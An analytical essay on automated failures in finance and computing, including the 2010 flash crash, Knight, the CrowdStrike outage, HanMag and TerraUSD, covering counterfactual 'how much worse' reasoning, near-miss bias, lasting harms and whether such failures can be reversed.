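Automatic safeguards were mostly responsible for keeping Citigroup's sales to $1.4 billion, and partly responsible for ending the 2010 fall in futures. In both cases, someone had set a limit in advance, and the software enforced it without waiting for a person to understand the problem. Automatic safeguards helped much less at Knight, which had no kill switch for the faulty program. CrowdStrike's checks also failed to stop its update.

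Human backstops are people who can halt, correct or pay for an automated failure after it starts. They ended the Knight and CrowdStrike failures, but they were unreliable. Knight's staff spread the faulty code to seven more servers before stopping it, and Citigroup's monitoring staff missed an error that was moving prices across Europe.

Besides safeguards and rescues, chance and ordinary trading decisions limited these failures. Buyers seeking a profit ended most mini flash crashes. Knight's unwanted purchases and sales happened to be nearly equal. Citigroup's trader had chosen an algorithm that spread the selling over the whole day, which is a common way to get a better price. When the trader cancelled after 14 minutes, the algorithm had sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion it had received. A faster algorithm could have sold far more in that time with the same safeguards in place.

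This weakens the premise that failures stayed limited because of features that will persist. Exchanges can keep their price limits indefinitely, and profit-seeking buyers will probably remain in markets. But crashed computers have no equivalent of those buyers, and nobody can count on a trader happening to open the right screen.

### When failures outrun the people

People can reliably stop failures only if problems arrive more slowly than people can fix them. Suppose a team can restart ten systems an hour. If eight fail every hour, the team keeps up. If 15 fail every hour, the failure doesn't end, even though the team is working as well as before, because the backlog grows by five systems an hour and reaches 120 after a day.

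Citigroup's monitoring failed in a similar way. At five seconds per alert, one person would have needed almost 24 minutes to read all 284 alerts, and the trader cancelled the order after 14 minutes. On August 24, 2015, the staff in New York who opened trading in shares by hand fell behind electronic markets, which were already trading funds that held those shares. Backlogs also slowed the recovery from the 2025 AWS outage.

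More staff would help, and so would making better use of existing staff. Citigroup lost $2.7 million in 2018 after employees missed an alert on a monitoring system that did not rank alerts by size. Min and Borch recommend that trading firms copy organisations such as air traffic control, which have avoided serious accidents for long periods by reporting small errors early and letting the people with the most expertise make decisions in an emergency. People still need time to respond, so this approach works best when an automatic halt has already stopped the damage.

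Halting a system works as a safeguard only if stopping it is safe. Share markets close every night, so a 15-minute stop does relatively little harm, and the rules specify when trading can resume. But stopping a hospital's computers interrupts the work that depends on them.

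## How much worse could the same failures have been?

Several of these failures stayed small partly through luck. We can judge how much the luck mattered by keeping the fault the same, changing one circumstance and working out what would have followed. If ordinary changes lead to much larger losses, the real outcomes are weaker evidence that failures stay bounded.

Gordon Woo, who studies catastrophes for the insurance industry, has turned this question into a method. Insurers usually estimate risk from past losses, which they treat as fixed. Woo's *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (2021) treats history as one of the ways events could have gone. A downward counterfactual is a version in which they went worse, and an upward counterfactual is one in which they went better. *Reimagining History* (Lloyd's, 2017) considers a downward counterfactual in which the wind blew onshore when a tsunami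 struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011.

The risk-modelling company RMS gives a computing example in an article also called *Reimagining History* (2017). The WannaCry software, which locked people's files and demanded a ransom, spread in May 2017, two months after Microsoft had released a fix for the weakness it used. RMS thinks the global loss might have been about ten times as large if WannaCry had spread before the fix. This example changes only the date of the attack, and the loss would have been larger because nobody could have installed the fix.

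To argue that a failure could have been worse, we need a change that could easily have happened and a mechanism for each step from there to the larger loss. Otherwise, we could invent a disaster by changing enough things at once. We should also look for upward counterfactuals, in which the outcome is better. If as many ordinary changes would have made a failure harmless as would have made it worse, the real outcome was not especially lucky.

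### Was the 2010 crash lucky in its hour?

In *The Global Financial Markets*, a paper for a UK government review of computer trading, Cliff and Northrop argue that only lucky timing kept the 2010 crash from becoming a global collapse. They point out that the official account doesn't give the time of day as a cause, so the crash could have come at any hour. In their scenario, it comes just before the 4:00 pm close, and the market shuts before prices can recover. Traders in Tokyo see New York's biggest one-day fall, with no explanation and a possible Greek default in the news, and they sell. European markets follow, which makes the Greek crisis worse.

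Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, worried about a morning crash instead. He said that with European markets still open, "it could have instigated a global economic event". Cliff and Northrop think a crash at the close would have been far worse. They are probably right, since European traders would also have seen prices recover within minutes. A morning crash would also have met more buyers, because standing offers to buy E-minis were more than twice as large early that morning as by 2:30 pm.

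A crash has to come at quite an exact time to coincide with the close. Most large companies' shares hit bottom at about 2:47, so the crash would have had to come about an hour and a quarter later. Prices were badly wrong for roughly 15 minutes of the 390-minute trading day. If the crash was equally likely at any minute, there was about a 4 percent chance that the close would fall within those 15 minutes. That chance is small but not negligible, and every similar crash would carry the same risk. US exchanges also set closing prices in an auction, which might have attracted some of the missing buyers.

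If stocks had closed low, traders could still have seen newer prices in E-minis, which trade almost around the clock. In 2010 E-minis regained more than 40 points within about three minutes of the pause. Tokyo opens four hours after New York closes, so traders there could have watched the futures price recover before they sold anything. But the recovery might have been weaker with the stock market shut. Many of the traders who bought E-minis near the bottom were probably also selling shares to limit their risk, and after 4:00 they could have done so only in the much thinner after-hours market.

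Cancelling trades would have helped a little. The exchanges could have announced that evening that they would cancel the one-cent trades, so traders abroad would have known that some of the prices were nonsense. But nearly all of the day's trades were at prices far inside the 60 percent cut-off for cancellation, so cancelling the worst ones would have left most of the Dow's fall in place. Cliff and Northrop also note that exchange rates swung wildly that afternoon, and that the currency markets had no procedure for cancelling trades.

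Cliff and Northrop say that selling would have been Tokyo's only rational reaction, which is too strong. A large fall without news can also look like a mistake, and false rumours of a mistyped order did circulate after the crash. Those rumours could have calmed people overnight. Fears about Greece would have encouraged selling, because they gave traders a believable reason for the fall.

Central banks could also have responded. They can lend to banks that run short of cash and buy bonds that nobody else wants, although they can't quickly make investors pay more for shares. May 6 was a Thursday, so markets had only one more trading day before the weekend. By the following Monday, European governments and the European Central Bank had announced emergency measures for the euro area.

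A crash at the close would therefore probably have made Friday much worse, and perhaps done lasting damage in Europe. A global collapse would also have required the futures price to stay low, traders in Tokyo to ignore the possibility of a mistake, and officials to fail over the weekend. Cliff and Northrop don't estimate how likely any of this was.

The outcome could also have been better. If the fund group had spread its selling over several hours, as it had done once before, there would probably have been no crash. The timing was also unlucky in one respect, because the order arrived when there were fewer buyers than in the morning.

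### What debt would have changed

Cliff and Northrop's argument depends on traders being frightened, but forced selling by indebted funds could have spread the crash even if everyone had stayed calm.

Researchers can use simulations to test how a crash like the one on May 6 might unfold with more debt in the market. Paulin and colleagues simulated about 83 minutes of trading in 50 assets, with 50 funds that had borrowed from one bank to buy them. They based the simulated traders on the groups that Kirilenko and colleagues identified in the 2010 data. To start a crash in one asset, the researchers added a large seller that followed the same 9 percent rule as the 2010 algorithm. They then watched whether the crash spread.

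The study varied the funds' leverage, meaning the amount borrowed for each dollar of a fund's own money. In the main comparison, the bank demanded action once a fund's leverage rose more than 1 percent above its starting level. The fund then sold part of each of its holdings until its leverage fell below the starting level. The percentages in the table come from the model's formula.

| Borrowed per $1 of own money | Fall in holdings that forces a fund to sell | Fall that wipes out a fund | Did defaults spread? |
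|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 0.40% | 40% | Rarely; never when each fund held at least three quarters of the assets |
| $2 | 0.33% | 33% | Mostly when each fund held only a few assets |
| $3 | 0.25% | 25% | Very often, unless each fund held very few assets |

If a fund has spread its money evenly over 25 assets and one of them falls 9 percent, the fund loses 0.36 percent. That loss forces it to sell if it borrowed $2 or $3 per dollar of its own money, but not if it borrowed $1.50. Its sales push down the other 24 assets, and other funds that own those assets have to sell too.

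When defaults did spread, they usually reached every fund, unless each fund held very few assets. The simulated market had a five-second pause much like the one in Chicago, which started when a price fell 1.3 percent within a second. The pause could stop a sudden fall in one asset, but it didn't prevent these collapses because it did nothing about the loans.

Overlap between the funds' holdings made defaults more likely at the two lower levels of borrowing. At the highest level, $3, more overlap often made them less likely. Funds with similar holdings put most of their money into the same popular assets and very little into some others. When the first crash hit one of those neglected assets, the losses were sometimes too small to force any fund to sell. The effect disappeared when Paulin and colleagues made every fund divide its money equally among its assets. Even with unequal holdings,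 a crash in a neglected asset often still brought down the whole system.

The results probably exaggerate the danger in one important way, because the simulated funds have no spare cash and must sell after a loss of well under 1 percent. Paulin and colleagues had no data on how strict real lenders are. When the simulated bank tolerated a rise in leverage of more than about 3 percent, crashes hardly spread from asset to asset. On the other hand, the simulation left out some real connections, such as options and other contracts that link one asset's price to another's. The $3 of borrowing is not extreme either, since they cite a range of $1 to $20 for hedge funds that trade shares. The simulation supports the fairly modest conclusion that a crash that is harmless in a market with little debt can ruin many funds in a market with more debt and strict lenders.

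### Knight and CrowdStrike in worse circumstances

Knight's fault could easily have happened on a more volatile day. Knight's long and short positions were nearly balanced, which protected it from a fall in the whole market but not from a fall in only the shares it owned. Those shares would have had to fall another 17 percent, while the ones it had sold short held steady, to wipe out the roughly $600 million of tangible equity that remained after its actual loss. That is unlikely in a day or two, even in a bad market.

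A volatile day would have created other problems, though. Trading pauses could have stopped Knight from selling some of its shares while their prices were falling. Knight also told its customers to use rival firms, but many such firms cut back or withdrew during the 2010 flash crash, so losing a firm as large as Knight would have mattered much more on a day like that.

A larger position would have been more dangerous for Knight itself, because three times as many unwanted shares could have used up all of its equity. This could plausibly have happened, since the fault struck on the first morning of a new trading program. If more customers had joined the program before the old code ran, Knight would probably have built up larger positions in the same 45 minutes. On the other hand, staff could have prevented the whole loss by acting on the warning emails.

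CrowdStrike released its faulty file at 04:09 UTC, just after midnight in New York and just after 5 am in London. Computers that were switched off for the next 78 minutes were unaffected, and they must have included many office computers in Europe and the Americas. Far more of those would have been on ten hours later, when it was mid-morning in New York and mid-afternoon in London. The hour was worse for Sydney, where it was early afternoon. But if the release had come during the day in Europe and America, CrowdStrike might have noticed the crashes sooner, and more people would have been sitting next to the computers that needed repair.

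A fault that destroyed data would have been much worse than the same crash at any other hour. Deleting the bad file would not have brought the data back, so each company would have had to restore its computers from backups, if it had them. An error in the core of Windows can damage a user's files if it writes to the wrong place, but CrowdStrike's error in July 2024 only tried to read a missing value. Losing data would have required a different fault. That possibility is a reasonable warning about software with so much access, but we can learn little from it about how lucky CrowdStrike's customers were.

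### Why people misread a lucky escape

People rarely ask these questions after a good outcome. *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* attributes this partly to outcome bias, the habit of giving too much weight to what actually happened. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decisions at Georgetown University, have tested something similar with near misses, events that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), they argue that managers fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and feel safer afterwards.

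Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, compared people who had been through a near miss with people who had not. According to Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*, a press release on the work, those who had escaped by chance said they would buy less flood insurance, sometimes none, and were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. Specialists in risk and natural disasters made the same mistake as the general public.

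A near miss can make people either more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes between seeing a near miss as a disaster that did not occur and seeing it as a disaster that almost happened. People who saw it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks the next time, while those who saw how close it had come were more inclined to take precautions. The pattern held for hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with varying expertise.

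A later experiment helps to explain why. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, told some participants about an earlier hurricane that had done no harm. These participants were less likely to protect themselves than those who heard nothing about earlier storms or heard about a near miss with obvious bad effects. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic, but it didn't change their general willingness to take risks.

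Evidence from a real fire is more mixed. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* found that residents thought the risk was lower after the fire missed them, but planned to take more precautions. The other studies are mostly about individuals facing bad weather, so they may not apply directly to regulators with months to investigate a crash.

CrowdStrike's decision to release its faulty rule fits the pattern. The company relied partly on four earlier releases that had caused no trouble, but the sensor already had the same fault, and only the wildcards in those rules had kept it harmless. Staff could not have recognised these releases as near misses, because nothing had visibly gone wrong. The 2010 crash was much easier to recognise as a near miss, though a description of it can sound either reassuring or alarming. Prices returned to sensible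 levels within about 20 minutes, but shortly before they recovered, two stop orders worth about $16 million had moved one of the world's busiest futures markets by six points in under a second.

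## What harm remained after the recoveries?

Share prices had mostly recovered by 3:00 pm on May 6, 2010, but the exchanges let sales stand if the price was less than 60 percent below its 2:40 level, so the sellers did not get their shares back.

Rochelle Rittmaster, a scientist in Colorado, was at work when the market fell. Moon (2010) reported in *Wall Street's new gamble* that a stop-loss order automatically sold her stock and cost her thousands of dollars. She thought the exchanges should cancel every trade made during the crash.

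Some investors had wrongly believed that a stop-loss order guaranteed the price they chose, according to Financial Advisor magazine. Suppose an investor has 200 shares worth $60 each at 2:40 and a stop-loss order at $54. She expects to lose about $1,200 at worst. But the price drops so fast that her shares sell for $30 each, and she receives $6,000. Minutes later the price is back at $60, and her $6,000 will buy only 100 shares. The sale stands because $30 is only 50 percent below the 2:40 price.

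Another investor sells 200 of the same shares at $23. That is below the $24 cut-off, so the exchange cancels his sale and returns his shares, which are worth $12,000. He ends up $6,000 better off than she does because he sold at a worse price.

Some sellers also owed tax. A year after the crash, a presenter on the radio programme Marketplace (2011) told the SEC's Mary Schapiro that listeners had received huge tax bills because of their stop-loss sales. Even a sale at a terrible price can be taxed, because the tax depends on the gain since purchase. If the investor in the example paid $10 a share, she has a taxable gain of $4,000 on a sale that cost her $6,000. If she buys the shares back at $60, she will owe less tax later, so she is only paying part of the tax earlier than she otherwise would.

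Schapiro (2010), in *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*, said that the crash triggered an estimated $2 billion or more of individual investors' stop-loss orders in half an hour. She did not have the actual sale prices, but as an illustration, she said those investors lost more than $200 million if they all sold at 10 percent below the closing price. The 10 percent, which she called "very conservative", may be too high, because nearly all the shares traded during the crash sold within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. The average loss was probably smaller unless most of these orders were in the worst-hit securities.

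James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, told Moon that the exchanges had to set a cutoff somewhere, and that cancelling too many trades would reward investors for their own bad decisions. He has a point, since investors could have used stop-limit orders, which set a minimum price. But a stop-limit order may not sell at all if the price falls straight past the minimum, so it would not have protected them as they wanted in a real crash.

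### Buyers whose trades were cancelled

Cancelling more trades would have helped more sellers but hurt buyers, including those who had already resold their shares. It could also have hurt firms that had hedged, meaning they had made a second trade to reduce their risk.

Suppose a firm pays $16,500 for units of an index fund that were worth $55,000 at 2:40. It also sells one E-mini future, solely to protect itself if the whole market keeps falling. That evening the stock exchange cancels the fund purchase because the price was 70 percent below the 2:40 level. The futures exchange cancelled no trades, so the sale of the future stands. If the E-mini has risen 40 points by then, the firm has lost $2,000 on the future and no longer has the gain on the fund that would have covered the loss.

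### Did investors lose trust?

Some evidence suggests that investors pulled back after the crash. Schapiro said in September 2010 that in every week since May 6, investors had taken more money out of equity mutual funds than they had put in. Brokers had also told the SEC that individual customers were trading less. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* cites the brokerage Themis Trading's figure of nearly $57 billion withdrawn from US stock funds between the crash and the end of August. Average daily trading volume was 15 percent lower than a year earlier.

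These figures don't show how much of the change was due to the crash. Schapiro acknowledged that there could be several reasons, and Europe's debt crisis was an obvious one. We would need to estimate how much money investors would have withdrawn anyway, perhaps by comparing US funds with similar funds in countries that had no flash crash. Schapiro also cited a survey in which fewer than half of the institutional investors who responded were confident in the market's structure, but this doesn't show that they were more confident before May 6.

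Investors still had the $57 billion, so it is also not a loss. Any harm would come from what happened next. Schapiro (2011) argued in *Remarks Before the Investment Company Institute's General Membership Meeting* that lower confidence makes it more expensive for companies to raise capital. This is plausible, but she did not estimate how much more companies paid because of the crash.

### What the CrowdStrike outage did to hospitals

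The direct harm from the 2010 flash crash was almost entirely financial, whereas the CrowdStrike outage also disrupted medical care. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements of that disruption.

The researchers were already scanning US hospitals' internet systems for signs of ransomware attacks. Every three hours, their software tried to contact each hospital's known internet addresses. They counted an outage when the number of replies differed from the recent average by at least two standard deviations, a larger change than usual. For a hospital that averaged 100 replies with a standard deviation of three, a drop to 94 would count. A separate scan checked the connections that other software uses to request patient records.

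Tully and colleagues detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34 percent. Only 93 of the 759 showed up in both scans, so either scan alone would have missed many of them. Failures in the record connections rose from an average of six a day in the previous two weeks to 128 on the day of the outage, so ordinary faults can't explain most of them.

The researchers then worked out what almost 1,100 disrupted services were for, by visiting their web pages and examining the code.

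| Purpose of the service | Number disrupted | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Patient care | 239 | Viewing scans, fetal monitoring, staff access to health records |
| Hospital operations | 169 | Staff schedules, printers, insurers' bill payments |
| Research | 58 | Clinical trial databases |
| Not relevant to care, or unidentified | 631 | Donation pages, software still being tested |

In the address scans, about 58 percent of disruptions ended within six hours, but about 8 percent lasted more than two days.

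The true number of affected hospitals could be higher or lower. Tully and colleagues could see the hospitals' systems only from outside, so they may have counted some outages that staff had worked around. They may also have missed outages in cloud services and in systems behind firewalls. They studied only organisations that used Epic's health-records software.

Tully and colleagues do not attribute any deaths to the outage, but they measured computers rather than patients and could not have detected any. They cite research linking the unplanned loss of clinical systems to a higher risk of medical errors, but say good data on what then happens to patients is lacking.

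The WannaCry attack of 2017 is a rough comparison. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* found that admissions fell at infected hospitals in England and that five hospitals had to divert emergency patients. It found no reported increase in deaths, but called mortality a crude measure of harm to patients. A moderate increase in deaths can be impossible to detect. If a group of hospitals would normally have 1,000 deaths in some period, chance alone will often move the number up or down by about 30, so 20 extra deaths would not stand out. A missed scan could also delay a diagnosis and cause harm months later, after the period researchers examined.

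### Cancelled flights and who pays for them

The outage caused Delta Air Lines to cancel about 7,000 flights, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The cancellations continued well into the following week. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated computer systems and its refusal to accept help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. If they are right, Delta could have prevented some of the harm to its passengers even after the update crashed its computers.

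Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024, alleging among other things that the company released the update without a staged rollout. In May 2025 a judge allowed Delta to pursue much of the case, including a claim of gross negligence, but did not decide whether CrowdStrike was liable. CrowdStrike's legal disclosures, *Commitments and Contingencies*, still included the case in June 2026.

Passengers have had less success. A federal court in Texas dismissed airline passengers' proposed class action against CrowdStrike because US law bars state-law claims related to airline services, as CrowdStrike announced in *U.S. District Court Dismisses Class Action Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* (Business Wire). The Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal without explaining its reasons in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026). In September 2026 a passenger asked the US Supreme Court to hear the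 case, according to Curley's *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* (2026). The dismissal depended on which law applied, so it doesn't show that the passengers suffered no harm.

United Airlines sued Homesite Insurance over a $5 million share of its CrowdStrike losses, saying that its seven other insurers had paid their shares (Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026)). Homesite argues that third parties have already fully compensated United (Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*).

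### Transfers and losses to society

A loss is a transfer if someone else gains the money, and a loss to society if nobody does, which leaves people worse off overall. The investor who sold 200 shares for $30 each lost $6,000, but whoever bought them gained $6,000. Schapiro said in 2011 that many short-term traders had a highly profitable day during the crash, while many individual investors lost money. Much of Knight's trading loss was also a transfer, since other traders bought shares cheaply from Knight or sold to it at inflated prices.

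Most of the harm from the CrowdStrike outage was a loss to society. When a hospital couldn't view a scan, no other hospital benefited, and technicians who spent days deleting a file could have been doing other work. If each cancelled Delta flight would have carried 100 people, and each of them lost five hours, Delta's cancellations alone wasted 3.5 million hours. Repairing every crashed computer at 15 minutes each would take less time, roughly 2.1 million hours.

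Lawsuits and insurance can change who bears such a loss, but they can't remove it. If Homesite pays United $5 million, that much of the loss moves from United to Homesite, and the flights remain cancelled. Adding United's losses to the insurers' payments would count the same harm twice. The legal disputes add to the total harm because they take up lawyers' and judges' time.

Transfers can still matter, because losing $6,000 may hurt a small investor much more than gaining it helps a trading firm. They can also cause a loss to society if they make people unwilling to invest, though the evidence from 2010 doesn't establish how often this happened.

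A share index can't show either kind of harm. It is based on current prices, so a share that has returned to $60 counts the same whether the original investor still owns it or had to sell it for $30. The index also leaves out the time people spent dealing with the crash.

Uptime figures have a similar problem. A hospital system that fails for a full day has worked for 99.7 percent of the year. The figure is the same whether the system displays donation pages or monitors unborn babies, and whether or not anyone needed it that day. CrowdStrike's figure of about 99 percent of sensors online after ten days doesn't include the work people could not do while their computers were down.

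### Can a failure be bounded if some of the harm is permanent?

These harms are consistent with the view that such failures stay bounded. People lose money and miss flights in ordinary weeks too, and a failure can permanently harm some of them without threatening the wider system. The stock market opened the day after the 2010 flash crash, and most of the hospital disruptions that Tully and colleagues detected were over within hours.

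But the lasting harm weakens the stronger claim that these failures were reversed. The 2010 crash was only partly reversed, and fixing the CrowdStrike outage could not undo the missed appointments. The systems recovered, but investors, passengers, patients and companies absorbed much of the harm.

We also have to count the harm when we judge how large a failure was. The 2010 crash looks like a 20-minute problem on a price chart. The faulty CrowdStrike file was available for only 78 minutes, but passengers were still seeking compensation more than two years later. Anyone who wants to show that failures stay small needs to add up what people lost, and nobody has good figures for what patients lost.

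Financial losses are the easiest to reverse. An exchange can return an investor's shares, or someone can pay her the $6,000 she lost, and she is back where she started apart from the trouble and delay. A patient whose treatment came too late might receive the same amount and still be permanently worse off.

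## Which automated failures were never reversed?

Exchanges cancelled the worst trades of the 2010 crash the same evening. In several other automated failures, the transactions stood, and people who lost money could get it back only if someone chose to return it or a court ordered them to.

### Mistaken trades that stood

On December 8, 2005, a trader at Mizuho Securities, a Japanese brokerage, meant to sell one share in the staffing firm J-Com for 610,000 yen but instead entered an order to sell 610,000 shares at 1 yen each. Wright points out in *Japan*, an article for the magazine Euromoney, that J-Com did not have that many shares in total.

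Mizuho tried several times to cancel the order but couldn't because of a fault in the exchange's software, according to a statement from the Tokyo Stock Exchange. It was J-Com's first day of trading, and buyers were offering 672,000 yen when the order arrived. The first sales made that the opening price, which set a lower limit of 572,000 yen for the day. The software moved the unsold part of Mizuho's order up to that limit, which prevented sales at 1 yen but triggered the fault. The software couldn't cancel an order it had moved this way while buyers were still filling it.

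Mizuho had to buy shares back at a loss, as Finextra reported, and put the total at 40.7 billion yen. In 2009 a court ordered the exchange to pay about 10.7 billion yen plus late-payment charges. An appeal court upheld the award in 2013 because the exchange should have suspended trading promptly (The Japan Times (2013)). According to InvestmentNews' *$121M award for botched transaction rocks Tokyo exchange*, the first court put 70 percent of the blame on the exchange. Seventy percent of the whole loss is about 28 billion yen, so the court evidently applied that share to only part of the loss, presumably the part incurred after trading should have stopped. Mizuho bore the other 30 billion yen.

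Everbright Securities, a Chinese brokerage, had a more fully automated failure on August 16, 2013. The Chinese regulator blamed design defects in the firm's arbitrage software, including a failed control on how much it could buy, according to a statement quoted in WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*. The software sent 23.4 billion yuan of buy orders, of which 7.27 billion yuan went through. The main Shanghai share index jumped 5.96 percent in about two minutes, fell back, and ended the day down 0.64 percent, according to FinanceAsia's *China Everbright Securities shares plunge after fine*.

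Prices therefore recovered, but the exchange cancelled no trades. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* explained that Chinese law protected trades that followed the rules, and each of Everbright's orders had followed them. Cancelling would also have hurt investors who had sold at high prices, and there was no precedent for deciding which trades to cancel.

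Other investors had bought shares because the index was surging, and Chinese rules kept them from selling until the next trading day, Monday. Someone who put 10,000 yuan into the index at its peak had about 9,380 yuan at Friday's close.

After the error, Everbright protected itself by selling 1.85 billion yuan of shares through exchange-traded funds and betting on a falling index with 7,130 futures contracts. China Daily's *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright* (2013) reported that the regulator treated this as insider trading, fined the firm 523 million yuan and banned four managers from the markets for life. The fine was much larger than the trading loss, which Bloomberg (2013) put at about 194 million yuan at that day's closing prices.

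The Shanghai exchange also reviewed how exchanges elsewhere had handled mistaken orders. The trades they cancelled, mostly in the US, had obviously wrong prices. They usually let a trade stand if only the quantity was wrong, as when a Taiwanese broker bought shares for NT$8 billion instead of NT$80 million in 2005. An exchange can check a price against the market, but it can't easily tell whether a customer meant to buy a hundred times as many shares. This matters for software errors because a faulty program can send thousands of orders that each look normal.

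### A broker that could not pay

HanMag Securities, a small South Korean broker, lost 46.2 billion won (more than $40 million) in 143 seconds on December 12, 2013. According to PostTrade 360 (2025), an employee setting up its trading algorithm entered a zero that caused a division by zero, and the algorithm made tens of thousands of bad trades in share-index options. HanMag had only about 20 billion won of equity.

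Korea Exchange could cancel trades only if the loss was at least 1 billion won and the firms on the other side agreed. An exchange official told the Financial Times that HanMag had applied to cancel just one order, which lost 550 million won (Financial Times' *South Korea exchange rushes to implement 'kill switch'*). HanMag also asked the exchange to withhold payment. The exchange refused and paid the other firms the next day from a fund brokers had built up together, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing*.

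Most of those firms gave back their gains, but Cassia Capital, a Singapore hedge fund, kept the roughly 36 billion won it had made. HanMag's bankruptcy trustee sued the fund and lost in April 2023.

HanMag's bankruptcy ended in October 2025. The firm owed 43.5 billion won and had 3.4 billion won left to pay it with, according to Bizhankook's *46 Billion Won Loss in 143 Seconds*. All of that 3.4 billion went to the exchange, which was still owed about 37.7 billion won and had no realistic way to recover it. The exchange had used money from a shared fund rather than its own, and *Korea clearing structure in question after HanMag trading error* reports that every member of its derivatives clearing system lost part of its contribution to that fund. Most of HanMag's loss, which was more than twice its equity, fell on firms that had made no mistake. Knight's owners could cover Knight's loss because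 the firm's equity was more than twice as large.

### Why payments become final

Settlement finality, the point after which nobody can undo a transaction, usually comes later than the trade itself. In 2010 most US share trades settled three days after they were made, so on the evening of the Flash Crash the exchanges could cancel thousands of trades before anyone had delivered shares or money. HanMag had less than a day before the exchange paid, and after that it depended on goodwill and the courts.

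Finality protects people who had no part in the error. Suppose a broker mistakenly sells shares to a fund, the fund resells them to an investor, and the investor pledges them to a bank for a loan. If an official cancels the first sale a month later, the fund has to return shares it no longer owns. If the official takes them back from the bank, the bank's loan is left without collateral. Lenders who feared this would be reluctant to accept recently traded shares as collateral. Finality makes the broker's loss permanent, but it keeps the error from disrupting later transactions.

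### A ledger that no one controls

Ethereum is a network of computers that jointly keep a record of who owns its currency, ether. The computers also run smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money automatically. No operator can correct a mistaken entry in the record.

Parity Technologies made Ethereum wallets that could require several owners to approve a payment. Many of them relied on one shared smart contract, which had no owner because Parity had never run the command that assigns one. On November 6, 2017, a user called devops199, who apparently thought the contract was an ordinary wallet, ran the command, became its owner and then deleted it. According to Parity's report, quoted by Sophos, the deletion locked 513,774 ether in 587 wallets, worth well over $100 million at the time. Three months earlier, according to the law firm Proskauer, someone had recommended that Parity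 run the command itself, but Parity had left the change for a later update.

Patrick McCorry, a cryptocurrency researcher, told Fortune (2017) that only a hard fork could restore the contract. A hard fork is a change to the network's rules that takes effect only if the people running its computers adopt it. Some users proposed one, but others objected, and the ether stayed frozen.

In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, and took millions of ether. The fund's code prevented the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks, during which a majority of Ethereum's users adopted a hard fork that moved it to where investors could reclaim it. A minority refused on principle and kept the old ledger going as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

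Reversal was therefore technically possible in both cases. The DAO's investors got it because the delay gave people time to argue and enough people thought the theft was worth splitting the network over. Victims can't count on either, especially if the loss affects only a few hundred wallets.

### A currency with no outside value

TerraUSD was a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar. Its designers relied on a swap instead of keeping a dollar in the bank for every coin. Anyone could trade one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of a second coin, Luna, which the system created on the spot, or trade a dollar's worth of Luna for one TerraUSD.

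If TerraUSD slips to $0.95, a trader can buy a million TerraUSD for $950,000, swap them for $1 million of new Luna, and sell the Luna for a $50,000 profit. The swap destroys the million TerraUSD, which reduces the supply and should push the price back toward a dollar.

This works only while other people want to buy the new Luna. If they don't, each sale pushes Luna's price down, and the next swap has to create more of it. The table shows how much new Luna the system creates when holders swap 100 million TerraUSD.

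| Price of Luna | New Luna created |
|---|---|
| $80 | 1.25 million |
| $10 | 10 million |
| $1 | 100 million |
| $0.01 | 10 billion |

Holders also had a reason to hurry. If 10 billion TerraUSD are in circulation and Luna's total value is $30 billion, a holder may feel safe. But if it drops to $5 billion, the holders can't all get a dollar back, and those who swap first do best.

Traders began exploiting these weaknesses on May 5, 2022, and a final attempt to restore the price failed on May 11, according to *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (2026). Both coins lost nearly all their value, and holders lost tens of billions of dollars. People had days to act, so this was not a machine-speed failure. But an automatic rule drove it, and the swaps meant to correct the price made the collapse worse.

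A share recovers from a mini flash crash because buyers think the company is worth more than the latest price. Buyers had no similar reason to buy TerraUSD, because its value depended on Luna, and people wanted Luna largely because of TerraUSD. By contrast, the rival coin USDC was backed by dollar reserves. In March 2023 its issuer, Circle, disclosed that about $3.3 billion of those reserves were in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just collapsed. USDC fell to about $0.88 but was back at $1 two days later, after regulators guaranteed the bank's deposits, as *Leveraging Large Language Models to Bridge Cross-Domain Transparency in Stablecoins* (2025) describes.

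### Forced sales that were final at once

On October 10, 2025, the US government announced new tariffs on Chinese imports, and cryptocurrency prices collapsed. Exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours (*Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure*, 2026). CoinGecko, a cryptocurrency data company, counted $3.21 billion of forced closures in a single minute.

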